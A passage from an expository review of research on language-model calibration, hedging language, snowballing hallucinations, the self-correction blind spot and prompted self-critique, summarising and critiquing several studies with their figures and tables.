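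| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | over 99% | 76% |

The Llama row is only a rough guide because the figures conflict. The paper gives 83% for Llama's confident wrong answers alone, but another of its tables gives 80% for all of Llama's wrong answers.

The warning notes barely changed the models' confidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the notes removed no facts, and accuracy hardly changed either. GPT-4o was right on 78% of the questions without a note and 80% with the strongest one, so it had little reason to lower its confidence. The clearer problem is that four of the five models were overconfident from the start.

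Removing the correct option is a harsher but artificial test. The patient description is still complete, so a model that could work out the right answer would find it missing from the list, which is not quite the same as lacking information. This may explain some of the low abstention rates, but not why Mistral was more than 99% confident in its choices. GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o, but its stated confidence fell from 81% to 69%, which reflected some of the uncertainty that its choices did not.

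The researchers also compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it assigned to its chosen option. In the test without a correct option, Llama's stated confidence averaged 97%, but it assigned its choice a probability of 28%, barely above the 25% expected from a random pick among four options. For Mistral, the two figures were over 99% and 66%. GPT-4o's were close, at 86% and 88%, so its internal probability would not have revealed the problem either.

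### Hedging words

Most answers contain no percentage, so a reader has to judge the model's confidence from phrases such as "probably" or "I think". These phrases could be informative even if a model used them differently from people. If a model always used "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a reader could learn what the word meant in its answers. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets to see whether such phrases correspond to consistent levels of confidence.

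Liu and Cohan prompted the model to answer briefly and to hedge where it was uncertain, at most once per sentence. To measure confidence in a sentence, they sampled further answers to the same question and had another model count how many contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, confidence was 80%. For each hedge, they then averaged the confidence of the sentences that contained it.

A model's average confidence differed little from one hedge to another. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was 8% of their mean for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16% for GPT-5 and 29% for Llama 3.1 8B. If the mean were 80%, the averages for GPT-5's hedges would typically lie within about 13 points of it. The meaning of a hedge also changed with the subject. GPT-5's averages from one dataset differed from its measured confidence by 0.11 on new questions from that dataset and by 0.26 on questions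 from other datasets.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges fairly consistently across datasets, with a correlation of 0.68 or more. Much of this consistency came from sentences without a hedge, which Liu and Cohan counted as a separate category. When they left these out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge, but little from which hedge it is. Because the study measures confidence by agreement between samples, an error that a model repeats across samples counts as a confident answer.

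Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave models the probabilities to put into words, so their test did not depend on the models having stable confidence of their own. They simulated the output of a forecasting program, such as one that predicts floods, and gave nine models 100 probability estimates per forecast. The models had to describe the forecast's likelihood with one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and its uncertainty with one of seven other phrases.

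The nine models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but the phrases often did not follow the order of the underlying numbers, especially for uncertainty. Giving the models a ready-made summary of each forecast made their choices depend less on the subject but did not correct them. Information was therefore lost when the models turned numbers into phrases. Six of them had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, although GPT-5.4 was also included.

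### Training a model to express doubt

If a model has a signal of its own uncertainty but its wording omits it, training might connect the two. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of training this on factual questions. In one, the model states a confidence figure after its answer. In the other, it writes `<uncertain>` at any point in its reasoning where it is unsure of a fact.

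For the confidence figure, they used the reward for honest confidence that Wu and colleagues had derived. Training cut the share of the model's wrong answers that came with a confidence above 70% from 88.6% to 3.9%. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The effect on moderately confident errors is less clear, because the paper gives two figures for the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 50% after training, 34.9% in one analysis and 3.2% in another.

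Simpler methods helped less. Asking the untrained model whether its answer was true reduced the share of overconfident errors from 88.5% to 39.7%, and rescaling its figures afterwards left the share above 50%. Training on labelled examples reduced the share to between 7% and 9% but lowered accuracy by two to three points. The reward-based training left the model's internal representations almost unchanged, which suggests that it improved how the model reads out a signal already present.

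The marker has a different reward. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earns −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. Leaving the marker out therefore gives a higher expected score when p is above 4/7, or about 57%, assuming the marker doesn't change the answer. This discourages the model from hedging everything, and a further penalty applies if it writes the marker more than twice.

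After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker of uncertainty rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of questions, so about two in five wrong answers still carried no warning. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this gain may reflect better formatting rather than more knowledge. The untrained model wrote its answer on the required final line in only 59% of cases, while the trained model almost always did. If all replies without that line were marked wrong, the untrained model was right in about 30% of the replies that had it.

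A system can also use either signal to decide when to search for documents. On 2,500 questions, the model trained to state its confidence ran a search for 48% of them and answered 41.6% correctly. Accuracy was 28.4% with a search for every question and 25.9% with no searches.

### Turning a hidden signal into criticism

A writer can see from a confidence figure that something may be wrong, but not what to fix. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) tried to turn the internal signal into a written description of the fault. They worked with AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. If a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date, for example, the agent might make up a date, which is an unsupported claim, and book the flight.

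Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's Latent Critic is a small set of extra weights that runs alongside the unchanged model and reads the same text. When the model finishes a call to another program, a special token prompts the critic to write "ok", "wrong tool", or a fault such as "ungrounded: date". They trained it on conversations from 5,000 scenarios in which a simulated user gradually revealed a request.

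On 303 calls by the small model Qwen3-4B, the critic scored an AUROC of 0.966 for detecting invented values. A separate judge model of similar size, trained on the same data, scored 0.915. Semantic entropy scored 0.639 because the model often invented the same value every time. The critic named the exact field at fault in more than 80% of cases, but it could not predict the error in advance. It put the probability of a fault at about 16% after the agent had chosen a program, and at 95% once the agent wrote the name of the field whose value it was about to invent.

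Vijayvargiya and Lokesh then let the critic block faulty calls in 500 tasks and compared two messages sent to the agent. One reported only that the system had blocked a hallucination, while the other named the invented field.

| | No critic | General message | Message naming the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values sent by the agent that were correct | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Required values that the agent supplied | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
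| False rejections of sound calls | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |

After a block, the agent recovered in 37.0% of cases when the message named the field and in 23.9% when it did not. Without the field name, it often guessed again, either inventing another value for the same field or changing a different field.

The approach transferred unevenly. On unfamiliar programs, the critic scored 0.925 with Qwen but only 0.649 with a Llama-based agent, about the same as the separate judge. One person checked all the test labels, and the users were simulated. The signal also concerns only whether the user supplied a value, not doubt in general. The experiment does not show that a similar critic could flag an invented birthday, which can't be compared with anything in the conversation.

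### What readers do with confident wording

There is less direct evidence about readers than about models. Liu and Cohan did not include readers in their experiments, but they cite earlier research in which verbal expressions of confidence helped people judge a model's credibility and made teams of people and AI more accurate. They also cite work suggesting that overconfident text encourages people to rely on a model too much.

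Readers can also infer that a model is confident when it doesn't say so. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method called LACIE, which distinguishes explicit signals, such as "I'm not sure", from implicit ones, such as added detail, a backstory or a claim to expertise. The false dissertation titles in the first section came with a university and a year, and details like these can make a guess look like a looked-up fact.

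Readers may still misunderstand the risk when hedges replace confident wording. According to the research that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues review, people interpret the same probability words very differently, and many people, including doctors, misread numerical probabilities. When the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed processed meat as a Group 1 carcinogen in 2015, the classification caused widespread alarm, largely because the public did not see that the label describes whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that hedging phrases are easy to understand but give no number, so answers are hard to compare.

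A common objection to making models express more doubt is that constant hedging makes them less useful. Guo and colleagues' comparison of warning systems supports this. One classifier, using only surface features of the replies, flagged 92.5% of the answers and caught 96% of the wrong ones. But 75% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 73% of all answers, so the flags were almost uninformative. The model trained to write the marker flagged 59% of its answers. Of those, 80% were wrong, compared with 53% of all its answers, and 72% of the unflagged answers were right.

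The objection is therefore a good argument against indiscriminate hedging, but not against hedging that separates likely errors from likely right answers. Prompting alone may not produce such hedging. When Liu and Cohan told four models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, measured confidence varied less between hedges in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% to 13% of the mean.

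## Why a model overlooks errors in its own text

A language model predicts each token from the text so far, so an early false statement becomes part of the input for the rest of its answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can lead to errors the model would not otherwise make. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered no and added that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered no. Zhang and colleagues call this a snowballed hallucination, a false claim that a model makes to support an earlier mistake but rejects when the claim appears alone.

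### Answer first, reasons afterwards

Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,500 yes/no questions, 500 each on whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of 12 flights contained a route between two cities. Justifying a wrong answer requires a specific false claim, such as an incorrect factorization, the name of a senator who does not fit, or a flight that does not exist.

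GPT-3.5 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 96% of the time. Zhang and colleagues blame this habit for the models' errors. A model has to choose its first word in a single pass through its network, and theoretical results suggest that one pass is not enough to test whether a large number is prime or to trace a route through many flights. The first word is therefore partly a guess, and the explanation that follows has to support it to stay coherent.

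GPT-3.5 answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17%. The right answer was always "yes" for the primes and "no" for the senators and flights, so these figures partly reflect which way each model leans when it guesses. Zhang and colleagues then put the false supporting claims to the same models in new conversations. GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 87%. The peer-reviewed version, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2024), adds Llama 2 70B, which rejected 94%.

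All the claims in this check were false, so a model that generally tended to answer "no" would also do well. That tendency could explain some of the results for prime numbers, where the original mistake was also "no". It does not explain the results for senators and flights, where the models had first answered "yes".

Sampling more randomly did not help, but having the models reason before answering did. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", their error rates were 0% on the senators, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. Snowballing was still common in the remaining wrong replies, occurring in about 95% of GPT-4's. In one reply, GPT-3.5 listed three flights out of a city that had only two, and then built its route on the invented one.

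### Long answers and newer models

Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps without being told to, which removes much of the problem on yes/no puzzles. But long factual answers contain many claims and no single conclusion that the model could postpone. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that a claim in such an answer was more likely to be unsupported after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter version.

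Larger models make fewer errors overall, although the title suggests they are worse. The rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's rate after an unsupported claim was 1.71 times as high, or about 50%, which is still well below the smallest model's rate after either kind of claim.

Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure subject, so errors could cluster without one causing the next. Chakrabarti found the same pattern in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which removes only part of this confound. He also ran a stronger model alongside the writing model and, where the two diverged sharply, lowered the probability of tokens on which the gap between them was unusual. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% in six models, using the best setting for each. Although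 Chakrabarti held the average gap constant, some of the reduction may still have come from the stronger model's knowledge.

His results also show a weakness in semantic entropy, the check based on repeated sampling. In four Qwen3 models, it was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series. The later claims were nearly four times as numerous, so the check gave a weaker warning for most of the unsupported claims. Qwen3 models can run with or without a separate reasoning phase, and these figures do not isolate its effect.

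An error can also become harder to detect as later text builds on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports a test with 346 errors planted in a financial-analysis pipeline of four AI agents working in sequence. GPT-4o detected 72% of the errors at the first stage and 51% at the last. By then, a wrong figure had been carried into a calculation, then a paragraph, and finally an approved conclusion.

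### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't produce the right answer, or because it can but doesn't. To distinguish these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave models the same error in two places and compared how often they corrected it.

Chat programs label each piece of text as coming from the user or from the model. In Tsui's illustration, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the planted error is "The answer is 3." In the own-reply condition, the program places the error at the start of the model's reply for the model to continue, and the model ends its turn without correcting the error. In the user-message condition, the error follows the question in the user's message, and the model writes a new reply that corrects the answer to 2.

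The blind-spot rate compares the two conditions:

blind-spot rate = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A correction counts only if the model reaches the right final answer. The rate is 0 if the model corrects errors equally often in its own reply and in the user's message, and negative if it corrects its own reply more often. A rate of 1 means that it never corrects errors in its own reply but sometimes corrects them in the user's message. Tsui sets the rate to 0 for a model that corrects nothing in the user's message. On trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 42.7% of errors in its own reply and 99.7% in the user's message, so its rate was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

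Tsui used three sets of errors. The trivial set has 286 questions like the one above. The school-mathematics set has 1,313 worked solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The harder set has 448 mathematics solutions containing actual mistakes by language models. He tested 14 open models without a reasoning phase and had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the results. Gemini and two other models all gave the same grade to 95% of a sample of 238 replies.

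| Errors (average of 14 models) | Corrected in user's message | Corrected in own reply | Corrected in own reply after adding "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind-spot rate was 64.5%, but the models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B, with reasoning turned off, corrected 0.4%. Four of the models were also tested on logical deduction and object tracking, where the average rate was 62.8%.

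Among closed models, the rate was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Few companies let outsiders insert text into a model's reply, so Tsui tested few closed models. Newer models have since replaced both, so their rates are weak evidence about the best closed models of 2026.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind-spot rate by 89.3%, to about 7%, so the models were able to correct most of these errors. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

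The comparison has two weaknesses. First, "The answer is 3." looks like a finished reply, so a model can naturally stop there, whereas a user's message always requires an answer. "Wait" makes stopping unlikely. The blind-spot rate may therefore partly measure how rarely a model reopens a finished statement without being asked, which is different from how it behaves when a prompt asks it to review its work. Second, every item contains an error, so the experiment cannot measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

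### Missing examples of correction

Tsui argues that models overlook their own errors because they rarely see anyone correct themselves during post-training. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, and synthetic examples inherit this preference. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in training sets. In five ordinary sets, the median example contained none. In two large sets of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170, although such text is much longer.

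Counts alone would not show that the missing examples cause the blind spot, so Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, more than 98% of them not about mathematics. The blind-spot rate fell by 76% on average across the three sets of errors, all of which involve simple or mathematical questions. On school mathematics, the share of errors the model corrected in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while the share it corrected in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Part of the drop in the blind-spot rate there came from the model correcting fewer of the user's errors, but most came from it correcting more of its own.

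Reasoning models had small or even negative blind-spot rates, and they often started their reply to a planted error with "Wait" unprompted. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-14B corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own reply without its reasoning phase and 84.3% with it. Without the reasoning phase but with "Wait" added, it corrected 86.8%.

This result also shows that training examples don't fully explain the problem, because the same trained weights correct errors in one mode but not in the other. Tsui therefore looked for a trace of the speaker label inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He averaged the difference in internal activity between the own-reply and user-message conditions, then shifted the model's state by that difference while it processed an error in its own reply. On school mathematics, a moderate shift raised Llama's correction rate from 1.9% to 25.8%, while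 a random shift of the same size left it at 1.9%. Adding "Wait" barely moved the models' states in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way, which Tsui does not explain.

### A mathematical account

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) claim to prove why generating a token makes a model less able to detect an error in it. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's internal state and combine the effects of successive generation steps into one matrix, whose spectral radius, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, the disturbance fades under repeated application of the matrix. They argue that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then persists and distorts the predictions the model would need to notice it.

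They also give a condition for when a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction. If κ is the relative size of the change that the word makes to the internal state, the condition is:

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The argument fails because the proof of this condition derives the opposite inequality, κ < (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), and then reverses it without a valid reason. Wherever the theory predicts a blind spot, any added token, even a comma, would also satisfy the condition. For Llama 3 8B, for example, Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.31, which makes the right-hand side −0.13, and κ cannot be negative. To explain the success of "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, but under their own theorem there is no blind spot at that value.

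More seriously, the theory does not explain the difference Tsui measured. Petrova and Vejsiu treat a user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance. But a token also becomes fixed text once the model has generated it, and Tsui inserted the error as text in both conditions. Petrova and Vejsiu also report an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% for four text models, but the rates they list are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 36%. Tsui's account has better support because he changed the training data and the internal state and saw the correction rate change.

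### Planted errors and natural errors

Planted errors are useful because the researcher knows that the model can usually fix them. For the same reason, they may be easier to fix than the errors a model makes itself. GPT-4.1 inserted the school-mathematics errors into solutions that many of the tested models could have completed correctly, whereas a model's own mistakes tend to occur where its knowledge or reasoning is weak.

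Tsui tested this on errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. The formula is uninformative here because the share corrected in the model's own reply is zero by definition. Instead, he moved each error into a user's message and counted how often the same model reached the right answer. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors across mathematical and factual questions, in samples of 76 to 274 errors. On factual questions, which are closest to the invented dates and titles in the earlier sections, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8%.

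In the user-message condition, Llama corrected 65% of the planted school-mathematics errors, 18% of the harder errors that other models had made, and about 10% of its own errors on a comparable mathematics test. Tsui therefore treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum share of errors that the models had the knowledge to fix, and warns that 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use. For the other 89% or more, the model may have lacked the knowledge or repeated the same faulty reasoning. Changing the speaker label would not have helped in those cases. The samples are small and larger models could do better, but on this evidence the blind spot accounts for only a modest part of the errors that small models leave in their answers.

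### Critics of their own reasoning

A related weakness appears even when the model's task is to find faults. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,872 step-by-step answers, written by six models, to multiple-choice questions about audio clips such as speech, music and background sounds. About 41% of the steps were wrong. Two other AI models labelled each step, and people then checked samples and resolved disagreements. Eleven models acted as critics and judged every step, scoring higher for rejecting wrong steps without rejecting right ones.

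All six writers also served as critics, so Zhao and colleagues compared each one's score on its own answers with its score on the others' answers. Four scored lower on their own answers, with the largest gaps for Step-Audio-R1 and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, the two strongest open critics overall. The other two, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, scored higher on their own.

The speaker label cannot easily explain this gap, because the critics received every answer as material to judge. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model fails in the same ways when it reviews as when it writes. If it wrongly detects a barking dog in a recording while answering, it may detect the dog again while reviewing and accept the false step. This differs from a judge's preference for its own style, since the critics had to decide whether each step was true, not which answer was better.

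Differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern. Stronger models probably make fewer crude mistakes, so the errors left in their answers may be harder for any critic to find. Comparing all the critics' scores on each writer's answers would help separate the two explanations. The result covers only six models and one type of question, so it is a reason to test critics separately on their own writing, but it does not prove that stronger critics are generally blinder to their own errors.

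## Asking a model to criticise its own answer

In Tsui's experiments, adding the word "Wait" led models to correct most of the errors planted in their own replies. Prompted self-critique means explicitly asking a model to review its own answer, without special training or outside information. Two papers from 2023 made the method popular and reported large gains, but later studies traced much of the improvement to flaws in the experiments.

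### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, ran a single model in a loop with separate prompts for drafting, criticising and revising:

1. The model receives the task and writes a draft.
2. It receives the task and the draft, and writes feedback.
3. The program returns the draft if the feedback contains a signal to stop, or if the loop has reached its limit, which was four rounds in the experiments.
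4. Otherwise the model receives the task with all the earlier drafts and feedback, writes a new draft, and returns to step 2.

Worked examples in the prompts show the model how to write feedback that points to a particular passage and proposes a change. In one case, the draft was a program that added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback was that the program was slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N+1)/2, which the revised program used.

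Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models of the time. With GPT-4, the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On a task that required a sentence to include up to 30 given words, GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45%. The largest gain was in chatbot replies, from 25.4% to 74.6%. These two figures are how often judges preferred the original and the revised reply when they compared the two, so they show a clear preference for the revision but not a 49-point rise in correct answers.

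Mathematics was the exception, with almost no gain in accuracy. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about 25% of its answers were wrong. Even if all its other feedback had correctly identified wrong answers, it would have caught at most 24% of them. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, accuracy rose by more than 5 points.

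Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases in which the loop had failed to improve a program or a mathematical solution. The feedback misidentified where the error was in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model applied good feedback incorrectly in only 6%, so most of the failures came from the criticism rather than the revision.

A loop also produces more text than a single answer, and the extra attempts alone might explain the gains. To check this, the researchers had ChatGPT write four separate drafts and asked people to compare them with the refined version. People still preferred the refined version to all four.

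### Chain-of-Verification

A model can also check the claims in a long answer one at a time. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a method on this idea. In their example, a user asks for politicians born in New York:

1. The model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It writes checking questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
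3. It answers them: Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It writes a new list that leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg.

The versions of the method differ mainly in what the prompt contains during step 3. The joint version uses one prompt to produce both the questions and their answers, so the draft is in the context throughout. The two-step version answers the questions in a new prompt without the draft, and the factored version gives each question its own prompt. A fourth version also compares each answer with the draft in a separate step before the model rewrites the draft.

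Hiding the draft matters because a model tends to continue from whatever is already in its prompt, as the snowballing experiments showed. If the draft gives New York as Bloomberg's birthplace, a model that can see the draft may copy the mistake into its check. The results fit this explanation. All the figures below are for Llama 65B, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

| Version | Right names in lists (56 questions) | Right names in harder lists (55 questions) | Supported facts in biographies |
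|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, with a separate comparison | – | – | 71.4% |

On the first set of lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68. It also cut the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. The trade-off was better for biographies, which shrank from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. Unsupported facts roughly halved, from 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

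The method depends on the checking questions being easier than the original one. Recalling where a named politician was born, for example, is easier than naming politicians born in a given city. Only about 17% of the names in the draft lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Open questions also gave higher precision than yes/no questions on the harder lists, 22% against 19%. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a stated fact whether or not it was right.

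The checks still rely on the same model's memory, so they would confirm an error that the model repeats consistently. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this concern about engineering and other specialised fields, where a model's knowledge is often incomplete or out of date. In the biography test, the search-based service Perplexity scored lower overall than the best version of Chain-of-Verification but higher on very rare facts.

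### Removing the answer key

If a model can correct its own answer when prompted, why did it not give the right one at first? *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined this question for reasoning tasks. Earlier studies had reported gains of about 7 points on school mathematics and 15 on common-sense questions. However, the programs in those studies compared each answer with the correct one and stopped asking for revisions as soon as they matched. The model therefore got another attempt at wrong answers but no chance to change a right one.

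Huang and colleagues ran the same procedure with and without this stopping rule. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. They used three public question sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice common-sense questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts, here without documents). GPT-3.5 answered every question in each set, while GPT-4 answered random samples of 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA.

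| Model and test | Single answer | Two rounds, stopping at a correct answer | Two rounds without the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (1,319 questions) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (1,221) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA (100) | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K (200) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA (200) | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
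| GPT-4, HotpotQA (100) | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Even the gains in the middle column are weak evidence that a model can correct itself. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would find the right one within two rounds half the time. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, it would reach about 88%, close to the 89.7% GPT-3.5 achieved.

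Some of the losses in the last column are too small to mean much. GPT-3.5's loss on HotpotQA is one question, and GPT-4's loss on CommonSenseQA is four. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be chance, and Llama 2 70B fell similarly, from 62.0% to 36.5% on mathematics and from 64.0% to 36.5% on common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer 74.7% of the time, and when it changed the answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to correct a wrong one.

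The wording of the request affected how much accuracy the models lost. One alternative prompt asked the model to check whether its answer was correct and to explain. After two rounds, GPT-4 Turbo was within half a percentage point of its original accuracy on both sets, at 91.0% on mathematics and 83.5% on common-sense questions. Llama 2 still fell to 41.5% and 43.0%. None of the three prompts tested on these two models raised accuracy above that of a single answer.

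Two rounds of review also take five calls to the model, which could instead produce five independent answers. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with a form of debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revised their own. On the full GSM8K set, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time, and two rounds of debate, nine responses in all, raised this to 83.0%. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%, and a vote over only three reached 82.5%.

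They did not run the same comparison for ordinary self-critique, but it would predictably do worse than voting. One round of self-critique takes three calls and lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K by 0.8 points, while a vote over three answers raised the accuracy of a slightly earlier version by 5.8 points.

### Weak first drafts

Reasoning is the hardest case for self-critique, so these results leave open whether the gains in *Self-Refine* were real. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and checked whether each study's comparison was fair. They count a comparison as fair only if the first answer is the best the system can produce with the same information and effort that later go into the review. Otherwise, the improvement may only reflect a weak first answer.

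Kamoi and colleagues found two main flaws in studies of prompting. Some studies used oracle feedback, which is information that only someone with the correct answer could give, such as the stopping rule that Huang and colleagues removed. They consider such experiments unrealistic because someone who already has the answer doesn't need the model.

Other studies gave the model a weak first prompt. In studies of harmful text, often only the revision prompt asked the model to avoid harm. For the first draft, some *Self-Refine* experiments used instructions or worked examples that did not match the task, including examples with the wrong target labels, while the later prompts were correct.

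Huang and colleagues measured this effect on writing text that includes a given list of words. The original first prompt did not clearly state that the model had to use every word, but the review checked for missing words.

| First prompt | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, as Madaan and colleagues reported | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Original prompt, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0% | 61.1% |
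| Prompt that asks for all the words | 81.8% | 75.1% |

Adding one instruction to the prompt therefore gave a better result in a single call than the review gave in seven, and reviewing this better draft made it worse. This also weakens the finding that people preferred a refined text to four unrefined drafts, because running a poor prompt four times does not add the missing instruction.

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that no major study had shown a model improving its best first answer through prompted feedback alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to the method. They identify the feedback as the bottleneck, as Madaan and colleagues' analysis of failed cases had suggested. Models can usually revise well when the criticism is reliable. Fine-tuning a model to give feedback can help, but that requires training the model rather than just writing a prompt.

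### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, disagree with Huang and colleagues, attributing the earlier losses to biased prompts and to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token.

One example is a multiple-choice question about where to find a snake in tall grass. GPT-3.5 first correctly chose "field". Asked to find problems with its answer and improve it, the model reasoned that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When asked only to verify whether the response was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

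Liu and colleagues compared three sets of prompts at zero temperature on six public tests. The first set, taken from Huang and colleagues, asked the model to find problems. The second asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. The third avoided wording that might hint at either verdict.

| Model (average accuracy) | Single answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
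| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

All four models improved on average with the neutral prompts, by between 0.6 and 1.1 points, but the gains were uneven. GPT-3.5 rose from 31% to 47% on the 100 HotpotQA questions, but only from 75.92% to 76.00% on CommonSenseQA, a difference of one question out of 1,221. Liu and colleagues report that the average gains are statistically significant, though they give no error bars and acknowledge that GPT models vary between runs even at zero temperature.

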